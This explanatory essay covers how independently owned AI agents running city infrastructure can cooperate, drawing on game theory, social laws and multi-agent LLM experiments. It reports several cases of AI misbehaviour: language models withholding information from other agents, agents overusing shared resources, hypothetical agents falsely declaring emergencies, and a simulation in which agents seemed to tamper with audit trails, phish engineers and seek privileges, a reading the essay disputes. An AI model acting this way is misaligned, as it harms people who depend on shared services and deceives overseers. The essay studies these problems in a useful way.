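# Shared social norms and cooperation among the AI agents that run a city

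## What does it mean for many AI agents to run one city?

An urban AI agent is software that observes part of a city, decides what to do and acts on behalf of a person or organisation, for minutes or months. Cities already use AI for paperwork, inspections and traffic lights, and researchers are designing agents that would control more of a city's infrastructure. If these agents have different owners but share the same streets, wires and budgets, someone has to settle how the agents treat one another, and no single owner can. One proposal is to give all the agents a common set of social norms, like those that let strangers form a queue without a police officer present.

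People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) distinguish traditional AI agents, which perform specific tasks on set instructions, from "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. The second kind is the one that matters for a city, because a system that makes its own plans can choose an action that nobody at a neighbouring utility foresaw. An agent's *principal* is the person or body it acts for, such as a power company, a city department or a tenant with a smart thermostat.

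Many of the newer designs use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, describe such an agent as a loop of perception, memory, planning, action and learning. An agent in charge of storm pumps would read the rain gauges and the water level in the drains, look up what happened in the last storm of that size, decide which pumps to start and in what order, send the commands, and afterwards adjust its methods based on which streets flooded. Han and colleagues call these agents "semi-embodied" because they can move water and stop cars through databases and control interfaces, without having a body as a robot does.

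### The river district

This invented example is set in a low-lying district beside a river on a July evening, with heavy rain forecast until morning. The district has a hospital and a large housing estate. One main power line feeds it, and one wide road runs out of it along the bank. Four AI agents work there, each with a different owner.

| Agent | Principal | What it controls | Its instruction in a storm |
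|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic agent | City transport department | Signals, road signs, lane closures | Get vehicles out of the district quickly |
| Grid agent | Private electricity company | Switches on the power lines | Keep as many customers supplied as the line can bear |
| Pumping agent | Regional water authority | Pumps, gates, storm drains | Keep water out of buildings |
| Relief agent | County emergency office | Vans, shelters, a relief budget | Bring people to shelter and supplies to people |

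Each instruction is sensible, but the resources the agents share cause trouble. Economists call a resource *common-pool* when it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. The river road is a common-pool resource, and so is the power line on nights when power is short. Any building connected to the line can draw current without asking, and the grid agent can cut off whole streets but not a single building that draws too much.

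Three failures can follow. *Hoarding* means taking or reserving more of a shared resource than one needs, in a way that harms others. The pumping agent, with no firm forecast of when the rain will end, might reserve twice the power its pumps can use, leaving the relief agent unable to charge its vans. *Unfair prioritisation* means serving some people or districts before others without a reason that those affected could accept. The grid agent might restore power first to the streets that file the most outage reports, leaving the housing estate dark until morning because many of its older tenants have never installed the reporting app. A *policy clash* occurs when two agents, each following its own instructions, take actions that cannot both succeed. The traffic agent might send departing cars down the river road in the same ten minutes in which the pumping agent opens a gate and floods that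 road to save the hospital basement.

No agent in these examples has malfunctioned or disobeyed. Hoarding and clashes require at least two parties, but the grid agent could treat the estate badly even if it were the only agent in the city. This difference is an early reason to doubt that one remedy will fit all three failures equally well.

### Norms, conventions and orders

A *social norm* is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove when someone breaks it. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri splits this into two expectations: that most people in your position comply, and that most people think you should comply and may hold it against you if you don't. On Bicchieri's account, people who have both expectations prefer to comply, but they may stop if they lose one, even if their opinion of the rule hasn't changed.

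A *convention* needs only the first expectation. People want to drive on the left if everyone else does, even if nobody would disapprove of their driving on the right. In the river district, a common format for reporting closed roads would be a convention, since once three of the agents use it, the fourth gains nothing by inventing its own. A rule against reserving more power than the forecast calls for would be a norm. The pumping agent could serve the water authority better, at least for one night, by breaking that rule while the other agents kept it, so convenience alone isn't enough to make it comply.

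The definition needs some translation for AI agents, because software does not disapprove of anything. An agent's expectation is a prediction that changes what it does next. Disapproval has to be an action, such as refusing the offender's next request for power or reporting the offender to its owner. An order from a principal is different from a norm. The water authority can instruct its agent to reserve no more than it needs, and a loyal agent will comply whatever the grid agent does. But the authority cannot give that order to anyone else's agent, and it may hesitate to restrain its own if the others stay unrestrained.

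A city's *normative foundation* is the whole set of norms, priorities and procedures that all its agents would share. Besides norms in the strict sense, it includes priorities, such as putting a hospital's power ahead of a shopping centre's, and procedures, such as one for what happens when two agents both need the river road.

### What cities run in 2026

Much of what cities call AI is a tool that does a single task and gives its output to an employee. New York is one of the few cities that publish a list of their AI tools. A 2022 law requires every agency to report each year on the machine-learning and predictive tools it uses to make or support decisions that affect the public. According to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026), the 2025 report lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022.

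*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares thirty deployments of such tools, ten of them local. In Seattle, software checks building plans for completeness and code violations before a human inspector sees them. At DC Water, Washington's water utility, a vision system looks for cracks and blockages in sewer video, and has cut the time to analyse one section from 75 minutes to 10. Dedyaev finds that the local systems are "predominantly modular and task-specific", run in relative isolation from one another, and rarely make binding decisions. Dedyaev chose the cases to bring out patterns rather than to be representative, so they cannot show how common any of this is.

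Two of the cases resemble that of the river district. Tampa uses live data and predictive models to decide where to put assistance points after a hurricane, and has set them up within hours instead of days. One risk Dedyaev lists for that system is that resources could drift towards politically significant areas. That would be unfair prioritisation, and it could happen with only one system and one owner.

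The other is Chattanooga, where the software adjusts the traffic lights itself rather than only giving advice, with priority for buses and emergency vehicles. The city keeps a digital twin of its road network, a computer model that sensors update continuously. Dedyaev reports 15–20% less time in traffic jams and a quarter fewer accidents at junctions, but also warns that tuning one area can worsen traffic further out, and that the choice between speed, safety and cleaner air is political.

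Chattanooga's system is an *automatic controller*, which operates one kind of equipment without human approval. Controllers are much older than the current wave of AI. Han and colleagues trace rule-based urban systems to the early 1980s. Their examples include SCOOT and SCATS, traffic-signal systems used in cities around the world, which apply fixed logic to sensor readings to retime the lights. From about 2015 researchers turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score, such as the negative of total waiting time. One such system, CoLight, lets controllers at neighbouring junctions exchange information so that each can take account of the others. Since 2022 researchers have also tried language models as controllers. Cooperation is fairly easy to achieve in these systems because one design team builds the controllers for all the junctions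 and gives them the same purpose, whereas the four agents by the river have no common designer or score.

Agents that act across systems are much rarer. Han and colleagues described the field in 2025 as still in its early stages. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space*, an October 2026 survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues, finds that city operations still rely on manual workflows and isolated systems for each domain. It offers its joined-up city system as a blueprint, with a research agenda. *The Agentic City*, from Data-Smart City Solutions at Harvard, presents itself as a vision, and its agents help residents with permits and pass service requests between departments rather than operate infrastructure such as floodgates.

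Dedyaev cites industry reports that most American cities of more than 100,000 people use at least one AI system. But a survey by the software vendor Euna Solutions, reported by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, found that fewer than 2% of local governments deploy AI across departments. A vendor's survey of finance and operations managers is weak evidence for the exact number, but the gap between the two figures is wide enough that it would remain even if they were quite inaccurate.

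Dubai has announced far more. In late 2026 its government presented a "City AI Agent" and 93 government AI agents, which it expects to free 812,000 working hours and save 151 million dirhams (about $41 million), according to Saseendran's *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a separate programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI at 33 government bodies. The federal government of the United Arab Emirates wants agentic AI to take on half of its operations, services and tasks within two years, according to webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (August 2026). Emirates 24|7's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026)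 reports that the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority announced on 3 December that it had made all 21 of its services agentic in five months.

These announcements don't show that agents already run a city. They report staff hours saved and the number of services, not how many pumps or substations an agent controls. Unlike the river district, Dubai has a single authority that supplies both electricity and water. This matters for norms because a grid agent and a pumping agent there would answer to the same principal, who could settle a dispute between them by giving an order. American cities are more divided, and Dedyaev found that none of the ten local governments builds its complex AI systems entirely in-house. They buy from vendors or work with universities and charities, so two agents on the same street may have different makers as well as different owners.

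The isolated systems that Dedyaev describes still affect the same streets, so their isolation is less of a safeguard than it may appear. Because they exchange no data, they cannot lead one another into error. But a signal controller and a pump controller with no link between them can both act on the river road, and neither has any warning of what the other is about to do.

### Loyal agents that do not get on

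The usual question about an AI agent is whether it does what its principal wants, which researchers call alignment. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, calls this "vertical" alignment in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* (2025), a talk at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Tang contrasts it with "horizontal" alignment, which asks whether many AI systems help people, and one another, to cooperate. In replies to readers, Tang credited this framing of horizontal alignment to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF).

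Success on the first question can make the second one harder. Tang attributes this to externalities, which are harms to people outside an arrangement. The water authority judges its pumping agent by whether buildings stay dry. The authority loses nothing when water ends up on the river road, and a more loyal and more capable agent will find more such places to put water. The drivers on that road are the concern of the traffic agent, which is also perfectly loyal.

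Tang proposes small local AI stewards, modelled on the *kami* of Japanese Shinto, spirits that each belong to a single river, forest or old tree. The guardian of the river has no ambition to manage the forest. Tang asks what would stop these AIs from fighting each other, and answers with rules that the stewards agree among themselves and a preference for solving problems locally. The question applies to any plan for narrow agents, because their remits can still overlap. All four agents in the river district have limited remits, but the river road falls within two of them, as a way out for cars and as a place to put water.

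One reader of the published talk objected that the scheme assumes AI systems are already mostly aligned, and so leaves the core problem unsolved. Tang agreed that there are two problems and said the proposal addresses the second. Another reader doubted that modest agents could last, since any group of AIs that dropped its limits would gain a huge advantage over the rest. Tang agreed that this holds in settings that favour attackers, and argued that societies should work to make defence easier than attack.

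The first objection is right that good relations among the agents don't make them loyal, so loyalty has to come from somewhere else. The four agents could get on well by leaving the housing estate dark all night, which would spare each of them a difficult trade-off but do nothing for the tenants. But even if all four agents were fully loyal, there would still be cars on the river road when the gate opens.

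## Why are well-meaning agents not enough?

If shared norms are a precondition for cooperation, they are necessary, and agents will not cooperate without them. A separate claim is that norms are sufficient, meaning that agents that share them will cooperate. A game with two agents and one power cable gives reason to doubt both claims and shows how little good intentions achieve by themselves.

### Two agents on one feeder

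Suppose the pumping agent and the relief agent depend on the same feeder, a cable that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. It can supply the pumps or the van chargers, but not both. Every hour, each agent chooses whether to draw power or wait, without knowing the other's choice. If both draw, the feeder trips and both lose badly. If only one draws, the other still gains something, since dry streets help the vans and charged vans take people out of flooded buildings. If both wait, little gets done. The numbers represent how well each agent's principal fares, in arbitrary units.

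| | Relief agent draws | Relief agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pumping agent draws** | −10 each | Pumping 6, relief 3 |
| **Pumping agent waits** | Pumping 3, relief 6 | 2 each |

An agent should wait if it expects the other to draw (for 3 rather than −10) and draw if it expects the other to wait (for 6 rather than 2). So there are two outcomes in which exactly one agent draws and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Each agent would rather be the one that draws, but the payoffs don't determine which one will.

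Without a rule, a history or a signal, neither agent has a reason to expect the other to give way. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each draws with probability p. An agent will randomise only if both choices have the same expected payoff. The expected payoff is −10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 16p, for drawing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for waiting. These are equal when p = 4/17, a little under one hour in four. The feeder then trips with probability (4/17)², about 5.5% of the time, and each agent averages about 2.24 an hour, compared with 2 if neither ever drew.

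Suppose the agents are as well-meaning as possible, and each cares only about the sum of the two payoffs. The sum is −20 if both draw, 9 if one does and 4 if neither does. Both agents want exactly one of them to draw, but they still don't know which. The best they can do is each draw with probability 5/34. This reduces trips to about 2% of hours and raises the average payoff to 2.37 each, which is 0.13 more than completely selfish agents get. No two agents that choose separately and use the same odds can do better than 2.37, whatever their motives.

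A rule of alternating turns does far better. If the pumps run in even hours and the chargers in odd ones, each agent averages 4.5. Neither has a reason to break the rule, because waiting in its own hour would earn it 2 instead of 6, and drawing in the other's hour would earn it −10 instead of 3. Most of the improvement comes from using hours that would otherwise be wasted. Without a rule, selfish agents both hold back at once in about 58% of hours, leaving the feeder idle in the middle of a flood, and this lowers their payoffs nearly twice as much as the trips do.

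The rule is a convention because each agent wants to follow it as long as the other does. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis also requires that everyone know this about the others and that a different rule would have worked. Giving the pumps the odd hours would work just as well, so the two agents only need to settle on the same version.

A convention can also be good enough without being the best possible, which *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) calls potential sub-optimality. For example, strict alternation reserves every odd hour for the chargers even when every van is fully charged.

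The game only partly supports the claim that shared social norms are necessary. To get past 2.37, the agents need a shared way to tell themselves apart, such as a clock with a rule attached. This could be a social norm, with disapproval for those who break it, but a message before each hour or a timetable signed by the two principals would also work.

### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose the electricity company now strengthens the feeder so it no longer trips. When both agents draw power, the voltage sags, the pumps and chargers run badly, and each agent gets 1. Suppose also that the flood has cut the road between the pumps and the vans. Neither agent's work then helps the other, so an agent that waits while the other draws gets 0 instead of 3. The other payoffs stay as they were.

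This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns more by drawing, whatever the other does (1 rather than 0 if the other draws, 6 rather than 2 if it waits). Yet when both draw, each earns 1, less than the 2 each would earn if both waited. Taking turns would be better still, at 3 each. But in every hour that belongs to the other agent, an agent earns 0 if it obeys the rule and 1 if it breaks it. Each can work out that its neighbour faces the same temptation. Both therefore draw every hour and earn 1, although they know the rule and would both gain if they both kept it.

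A penalty changes this if it reduces the offender's payoff by more than 1. If someone notices only half the breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. Disapproval without consequences doesn't reduce a software agent's payoff at all. In the simulated fishery of *Restitution Over Deterrence*, for example, one greedy agent emptied the stock within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the others.

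The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit emphasised this difference in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). A coordination norm helps people who already want to fit in with one another. A norm for a prisoner's dilemma needs sanctions, because each person is tempted to break it. Ullmann-Margalit also described norms of partiality, which protect the position of whoever is already ahead. On the feeder that trips, a rule that the pumps always go first would be stable, because the relief agent prefers 3 to −10. It would also leave the relief agent with half of what its neighbour gets every hour.

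### Traffic laws for robots

Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when a project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, found problems with two obvious solutions. Having a single programmer plan every robot's movements would be impractical, because no one person would control all the robots and each new arrival would mean reprogramming the rest. Letting the robots resolve each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by asking a central arbiter, could also fail, because without restrictions in advance there might be too many conflicts for the arbiter to handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

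One proposal is *social laws*, restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the other programmers obey too. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they won't meet head-on and don't have to negotiate.

Laws of this kind can be too strict as well as too loose. Shoham and Tennenholtz compared laws for robots on a square grid. Their simplest law makes every robot follow the same fixed loop through the whole grid. This prevents collisions even if the robots cannot see one another, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot could need almost 10,000 steps to reach an adjacent square. A more elaborate law, for robots that can see their immediate neighbours, also prevents collisions. It sets up one-way lanes and lets whichever robot reaches a junction first go first. If the grid is large and the robots are few, a trip as long as the grid is wide takes a robot about three times as long as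 it would alone.

Finding a useful law automatically is harder. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the system grows. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) suggests minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among several laws that would work.

All these guarantees hold only if every programmer abides by the law. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that the earlier theory had neglected this, and that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. Tennenholtz calls a law *stable* if no agent can improve its own worst case by breaking the law while the other agent obeys it. In some encounters, a law can be stable only if it leaves the agents a choice of actions instead of dictating a single action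 to each. Other encounters have no stable law at all. On the feeder that sags, no stable law can guarantee both agents more than 1 in the same hour.

Social laws also complicate the claim that norms are necessary, because it is hard to find a system without them. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial social systems*, define an artificial social system as a set of restrictions on agents' behaviour and argue that practically every multi-agent system has one. Even an agreed message format could count under that definition. The claim that norms are necessary is then hard to dispute, but it gives a city little guidance.

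### Other ways to share the feeder

A more useful question is whether agents could cooperate without relying on norms, and what that would require instead.

One candidate is a common objective. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) represents goodwill as a number, λ, which is the weight an agent puts on everyone's total payoff in addition to its own. On the sagging feeder, an agent that waits in its neighbour's hour gives up 1 of its own payoff but raises the total from 2 to 6, so it will wait if λ is above 1/4, even without a penalty. But two such agents each want to draw when the other waits and wait when the other draws, so they still have to settle whose turn it is.

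The goodwill also has to be mutual. A selfish agent could draw every hour and collect 6 each time, while its considerate neighbour waited and got 0. Huang and colleagues accept that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is some way to certify which agents are prosocial.

A central controller could assign the hours directly and skip the chargers' turn when the vans are full. But every principal would have to accept its authority. That is easy where one body owns both systems, as in Dubai with electricity and water, and much harder for the pumps and chargers beside the river. The controller also needs honest reports, and if declaring an emergency gets an agent more power, the agent has a reason to declare one even when there isn't one. Even if both reports are true, someone must still tell the controller whether the pumps or the vans matter more.

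Prices and contracts avoid the need for a single boss. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested choices produce a good result, such as an auction for each hour on the feeder. Huang and colleagues point out that the classical theory assumes that someone can observe every action and verify every outcome, and that the rules can spell out every contingency. Suppose the contract for the feeder distinguishes storms from calm nights, but cannot distinguish a storm in which the hospital basement is flooding from one in which a shelter is waiting for vans. The same rule then has to cover both storms, and it will be wrong in one of them.

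Huang and colleagues prove that whenever treating such situations as the same prevents the best outcome from being an equilibrium, some welfare is lost under every mechanism the contract's language allows. The proof is short because the assumption contains most of the argument. They note that the result fails where a contract can cover everything, but few city contracts could. Their definition of a mechanism also includes "soft norms", so a written norm that treats the same two nights as identical leaves the same loss.

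They conclude that agents must be both prosocial and well governed. In their simulations with language models, prosocial agents did better than selfish ones under every kind of contract they tried. But the theory supports a weaker conclusion than the title may suggest. It shows that the best outcome is *an* equilibrium for sufficiently prosocial agents. That was also true for the altruists on the tripping feeder, who earned 2.37 because they had no way to settle on one equilibrium.

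Reciprocity doesn't require goodwill or a contract. Suppose each agent on the sagging feeder takes turns until the other draws out of turn, and from then on draws every hour. An agent that breaks the rule gains 1 immediately, then earns 1 every hour instead of 6 every other hour. If δ is the chance that the two will meet for another hour, an agent whose turn it is to wait can expect a total of 6δ/(1 − δ²) from keeping the rule and 1/(1 − δ) from breaking it. It does at least as well by keeping the rule whenever δ is at least 1/5, a condition that neighbours on a feeder would easily meet. But each must be able to see who drew power, and they must already have settled on taking turns, because drawing every hour forever is also an equilibrium.

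*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these routes on language models. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points. In the scores below, 0% is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| What the researchers added to the game | Share of the cooperative gain |
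|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A record of past behaviour, with new partners each round | 23–32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players could let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of users who keep switching to whichever model scores best. The share of the cooperative gain achieved rose to about 99% or more in games with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 2% in games with nothing added.

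This is fairly strong evidence against necessity in the narrow sense. The models had selfish instructions, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned conforming to a social norm, yet under contracts they cooperated most of the time. The experiment made this easier, because its software enforced every contract perfectly. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that everyone acting selfishly remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so the players still need some reason to expect others to cooperate. Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly missed the better equilibrium even in the stag hunt, a game where an agent that expects its partner to cooperate gains nothing by cheating.

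### Are rules what make a society?

Several papers from 2026 argue for designing the group as well as the individual agent. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest version of this argument by including rules in its definition of a society of agents. Such a society must have four properties: rules and governance, autonomy, enough scale and complexity, and objectives that belong to individual agents. The rules cover which actions are allowed, what information is visible, how to settle conflicts and what follows from a violation. Agents that meet on the open internet without a common protocol, norms or a way to resolve disputes may interact constantly, but Lee, Bu and colleagues consider them only an aggregate.

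This is a definition, so it cannot show that an aggregate would fail to cooperate. Two robots from different makers that happen to keep right would avoid colliding whether or not anyone called them a society. The river district probably wouldn't meet the definition either, because four agents are too few for the scale that Lee and colleagues require. Their more testable claim is that aligning agents one at a time does not guarantee that the population is aligned. The feeder game illustrates how a population can be misaligned even when every agent is a perfect altruist.

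Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make a similar argument in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. "Aligned individual agents do not simply add up to a cooperative society", they write. They worry about "artificial commons", such as the computing power or the codebase that many agents share, where free-riding and overuse can reappear. They want researchers to test the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it works under, and to vary the rules as well as the model. They also ask how a group can keep its penalties proportionate and repair cooperation after a breach, rather than calling for more punishment.

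The paper is a research agenda and does not test the question experimentally. It is also not independent of *CoopEval* and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, because Zhijing Jin co-wrote all three. But other research groups have reached similar positions. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes aligning the whole system of roles, incentives and accountability around the agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out seven principles for doing this and holds that humans must keep legitimate authority over the agents' goals as a group.

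*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Google DeepMind, 2026) offers a reason why more capable agents might not solve the problem by themselves. Developers usually train an agent as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but deploying the agent changes the world it learned from. For example, a pumping agent trained on records of past storms would learn when the feeder tends to be free. Once the relief agent has learned from the same records, both will draw from it in the same quiet hours.

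There is little direct evidence from anything like a city government. In one informal simulation, twelve language-model agents ran a digital economy. Their jobs included building infrastructure, sharing out computing power, holding public funds, writing policy, settling disputes and dealing with fraud. Their goals were cooperative, such as ensuring fair access to the market. The simulation used Concordia, a software library modelled on tabletop role-playing games, in which a language model plays the game master and narrates what happens. Within two steps, the story included tampering with the timestamps of an audit trail, a phishing campaign against engineers and a suspicious request for extra privileges. The experimenter concluded that agents with good goals had turned to sabotage unprompted.

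The run does not support that conclusion. An agent "detected signs" of tampering, but the account does not identify an agent that chose to tamper. The game master may have invented the crimes because a cast with a security officer and an arbitrator suggests a crime story. Nobody ran the same agents under different rules for comparison. According to one account, prompts also aligned the agents with different nations, which would make the conflict less surprising.

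Better-controlled simulations also have limits. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that groups of language models often begin classic cooperation experiments much as people do, and that conventions formed with ten of twelve models. But the groups then develop differently from human ones. In four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, costly punishment lowered contributions, whereas it raises them among people. This mismatch matters less for a city than for a social scientist, since the agents by the river would be software too, but it is a reason not to assume that an institution that works on people will work on them.

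The twelve agents had a policy-maker, an arbitrator and a security agent that could impose sanctions, so they did have rules. Even if they really had sabotaged one another, the run would be evidence that rules are not enough for cooperation, but it would not show whether rules are necessary.

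## Do shared norms stop agents from hoarding?

Agents can hoard in two ways. *Greedy taking* means using more than a fair share of a resource because the agent benefits from using it. *Precautionary reserving* means claiming what the agent might need and leaving much of it unused. Almost all the experiments on AI agents simulate greedy taking. Precautionary reserving may be the bigger problem for a city, because a water authority earns nothing by running its pumps longer than necessary, but people will blame it if the pumps stop.

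### Four agents and one store of power

Suppose four agents share a battery site that recharges every day to 40 megawatt-hours (MWh). Each agent normally needs 8 MWh a night, and 12 in an emergency. At most one emergency happens at a time. If each agent keeps enough for its own emergency, they need 4 × 12 = 48 MWh, more than the site holds. If they pool their reserves, they need only 3 × 8 + 12 = 36 MWh.

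Without a pool, three agents might reserve 12 MWh each and leave 4 MWh for a fourth, half of what it needs on an ordinary night. If the night is calm, 12 of the 36 MWh they reserved go unused while the fourth agent runs short. No agent has used more than it needed, so a rule against wasteful use wouldn't help.

An agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If only one agent reserves 12 MWh, the remaining 28 still cover two normal needs and an emergency. If two agents do, the remaining 16 cover two normal needs but no emergency. The other two then have a reason to reserve 12 as well, and the slower of them ends up with 4. Similarly, depositors in a bank run withdraw money they would otherwise have left in the bank because they expect others to withdraw theirs. But if every agent trusts the pool, none gains by reserving extra. Pooling is therefore closer to a convention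 than to the prisoner's dilemma on the sagging feeder. The convention is fragile, though, because an agent loses nothing by holding a reservation it doesn't use, so even slight doubt makes reserving extra worthwhile.

A norm that only forbids hoarding is too vague to keep the pool working. The norm also has to require truthful reports of need, since an agent that calls an ordinary night an emergency gets 4 MWh more. The site can cover one real emergency and one false alarm (12 + 12 + 8 + 8 = 40 MWh), but a second false alarm raises the claims to 44 MWh. The norm also has to make agents release claims they no longer need. If three agents have emergencies on different nights and none of them lowers its claim afterwards, the claims again reach 44 MWh. Finally, the norm needs a cap that holds even in a real emergency, because an agent that took 20 MWh to be safe would leave the other three a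 total of 4 MWh short of their normal needs.

Agents may withhold information even when they gain nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put eight language models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, they automated one side of the communication at a time, and found that several capable models withheld information the others needed.

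### The race to claim first

Checking each request against the remaining capacity and refusing any that exceeds it isn't enough to prevent hoarding, as Ghoroghi (2026) explains in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*. This research agenda proposes a "verifier", software that uses a physical model of a building to check commands before they reach the equipment. Agents share physical margins, such as the spare capacity on a feeder or the heat a building can absorb before its rooms get too warm, and every approved command leaves less for the next one. Checking requests one by one therefore gives agents a reason to claim capacity before others do.

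On the battery site, the first three requests, for 12 MWh each, pass the check, which leaves 4 MWh for the fourth agent. Each check was correct, but the site ends up as it would have with no checks. An agent that learns from this will ask earlier the next night, and it will probably ask for more because the forecast is less certain then. The agent with the fastest software or the most nervous owner has its request filled, whatever its need.

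Ghoroghi concludes that the verifier needs a rule for allocating shared margins and treats the choice of rule as an open problem. One option would be to collect requests until a fixed time and weigh them together, so that asking earlier gives no advantage. But there may be little time for this. In Ghoroghi's worked example, an office building has 60 seconds to commit to cutting its electricity demand.

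### Fish, sheep and dirty water

The best-known experiment on hoarding is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024 or earlier. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they take more, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it collapses permanently. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river.

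The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most models never did, and several exhausted the resource in the first month.

These agents started without a norm, but in most of their conversations they agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. Piatti and colleagues then stopped agents running on the four most successful models from talking. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% compared with those that could.

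Adding one sentence to each agent's memory also increased survival by four months on average. The sentence stated how much each agent could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took that much. Piatti and colleagues call this *universalization*, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the number may have mattered as much as the moral idea. The team's other tests give this explanation some support. When a model had to choose a catch on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer.

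The limits agents agreed on were not very robust. In one variant, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted all year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In at least one run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

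### A village that votes on its rules

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made it harder for agents to calculate the right catch and gave them a formal way to adopt a norm. Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each round, a villager chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches α*eR* fish, where *R* is the current stock and α is a fixed efficiency, so the same effort catches fewer fish as the stock falls.

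If *S* fish are left after the harvest, the population grows by *rS*(1 − *S*/300). Growth is fastest at 150 fish and stops at 0 or 300. In the "harsh" setting, where *r* is 0.2, the lake can replace at most 15 fish a round, or 1.5 per villager. In the "rich" setting, where *r* is 0.6, it can replace at most 45, or 4.5 per villager.

The agents don't know these formulas, but they do know that each villager has to eat a fixed number of fish per round and will starve if its savings fall below zero. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so catching too few fish can end it, as can catching too many.

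Gupta and colleagues drew on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources, and gave the villagers three ways to influence one another:

- **Punishment:** A villager can reduce the savings of another that it thinks has broken the rules. The published settings make the penalty 10 and the cost to the punisher zero, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to enforce a norm.
- **Imitation:** Villagers see how hard others fished and how much they have earned, and may follow the successful ones.
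- **Voting:** Each villager proposes a short policy, and all of them vote. The winning text goes into everyone's instructions for the next round.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the design on simple rule-based programs. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation faded and the stock ran down faster. They then tested seven language models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each condition. The villagers began with altruistic maxims, selfish ones such as "Take as much as you can before others do", or a mixture.

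In the harsh setting, the three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started with altruistic maxims. The four smaller ones (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B) overfished and collapsed early regardless of their starting maxims. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually stopped around round 30. Smaller models often did better there with selfish maxims, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in the rich setting, and the starting maxims for 2%.

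To find out what voting and imitation contributed, Gupta and colleagues removed one or both from three of the models.

| What the villagers could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither vote nor imitate | 16.2 |
| Imitate only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 (implied by the other averages) |

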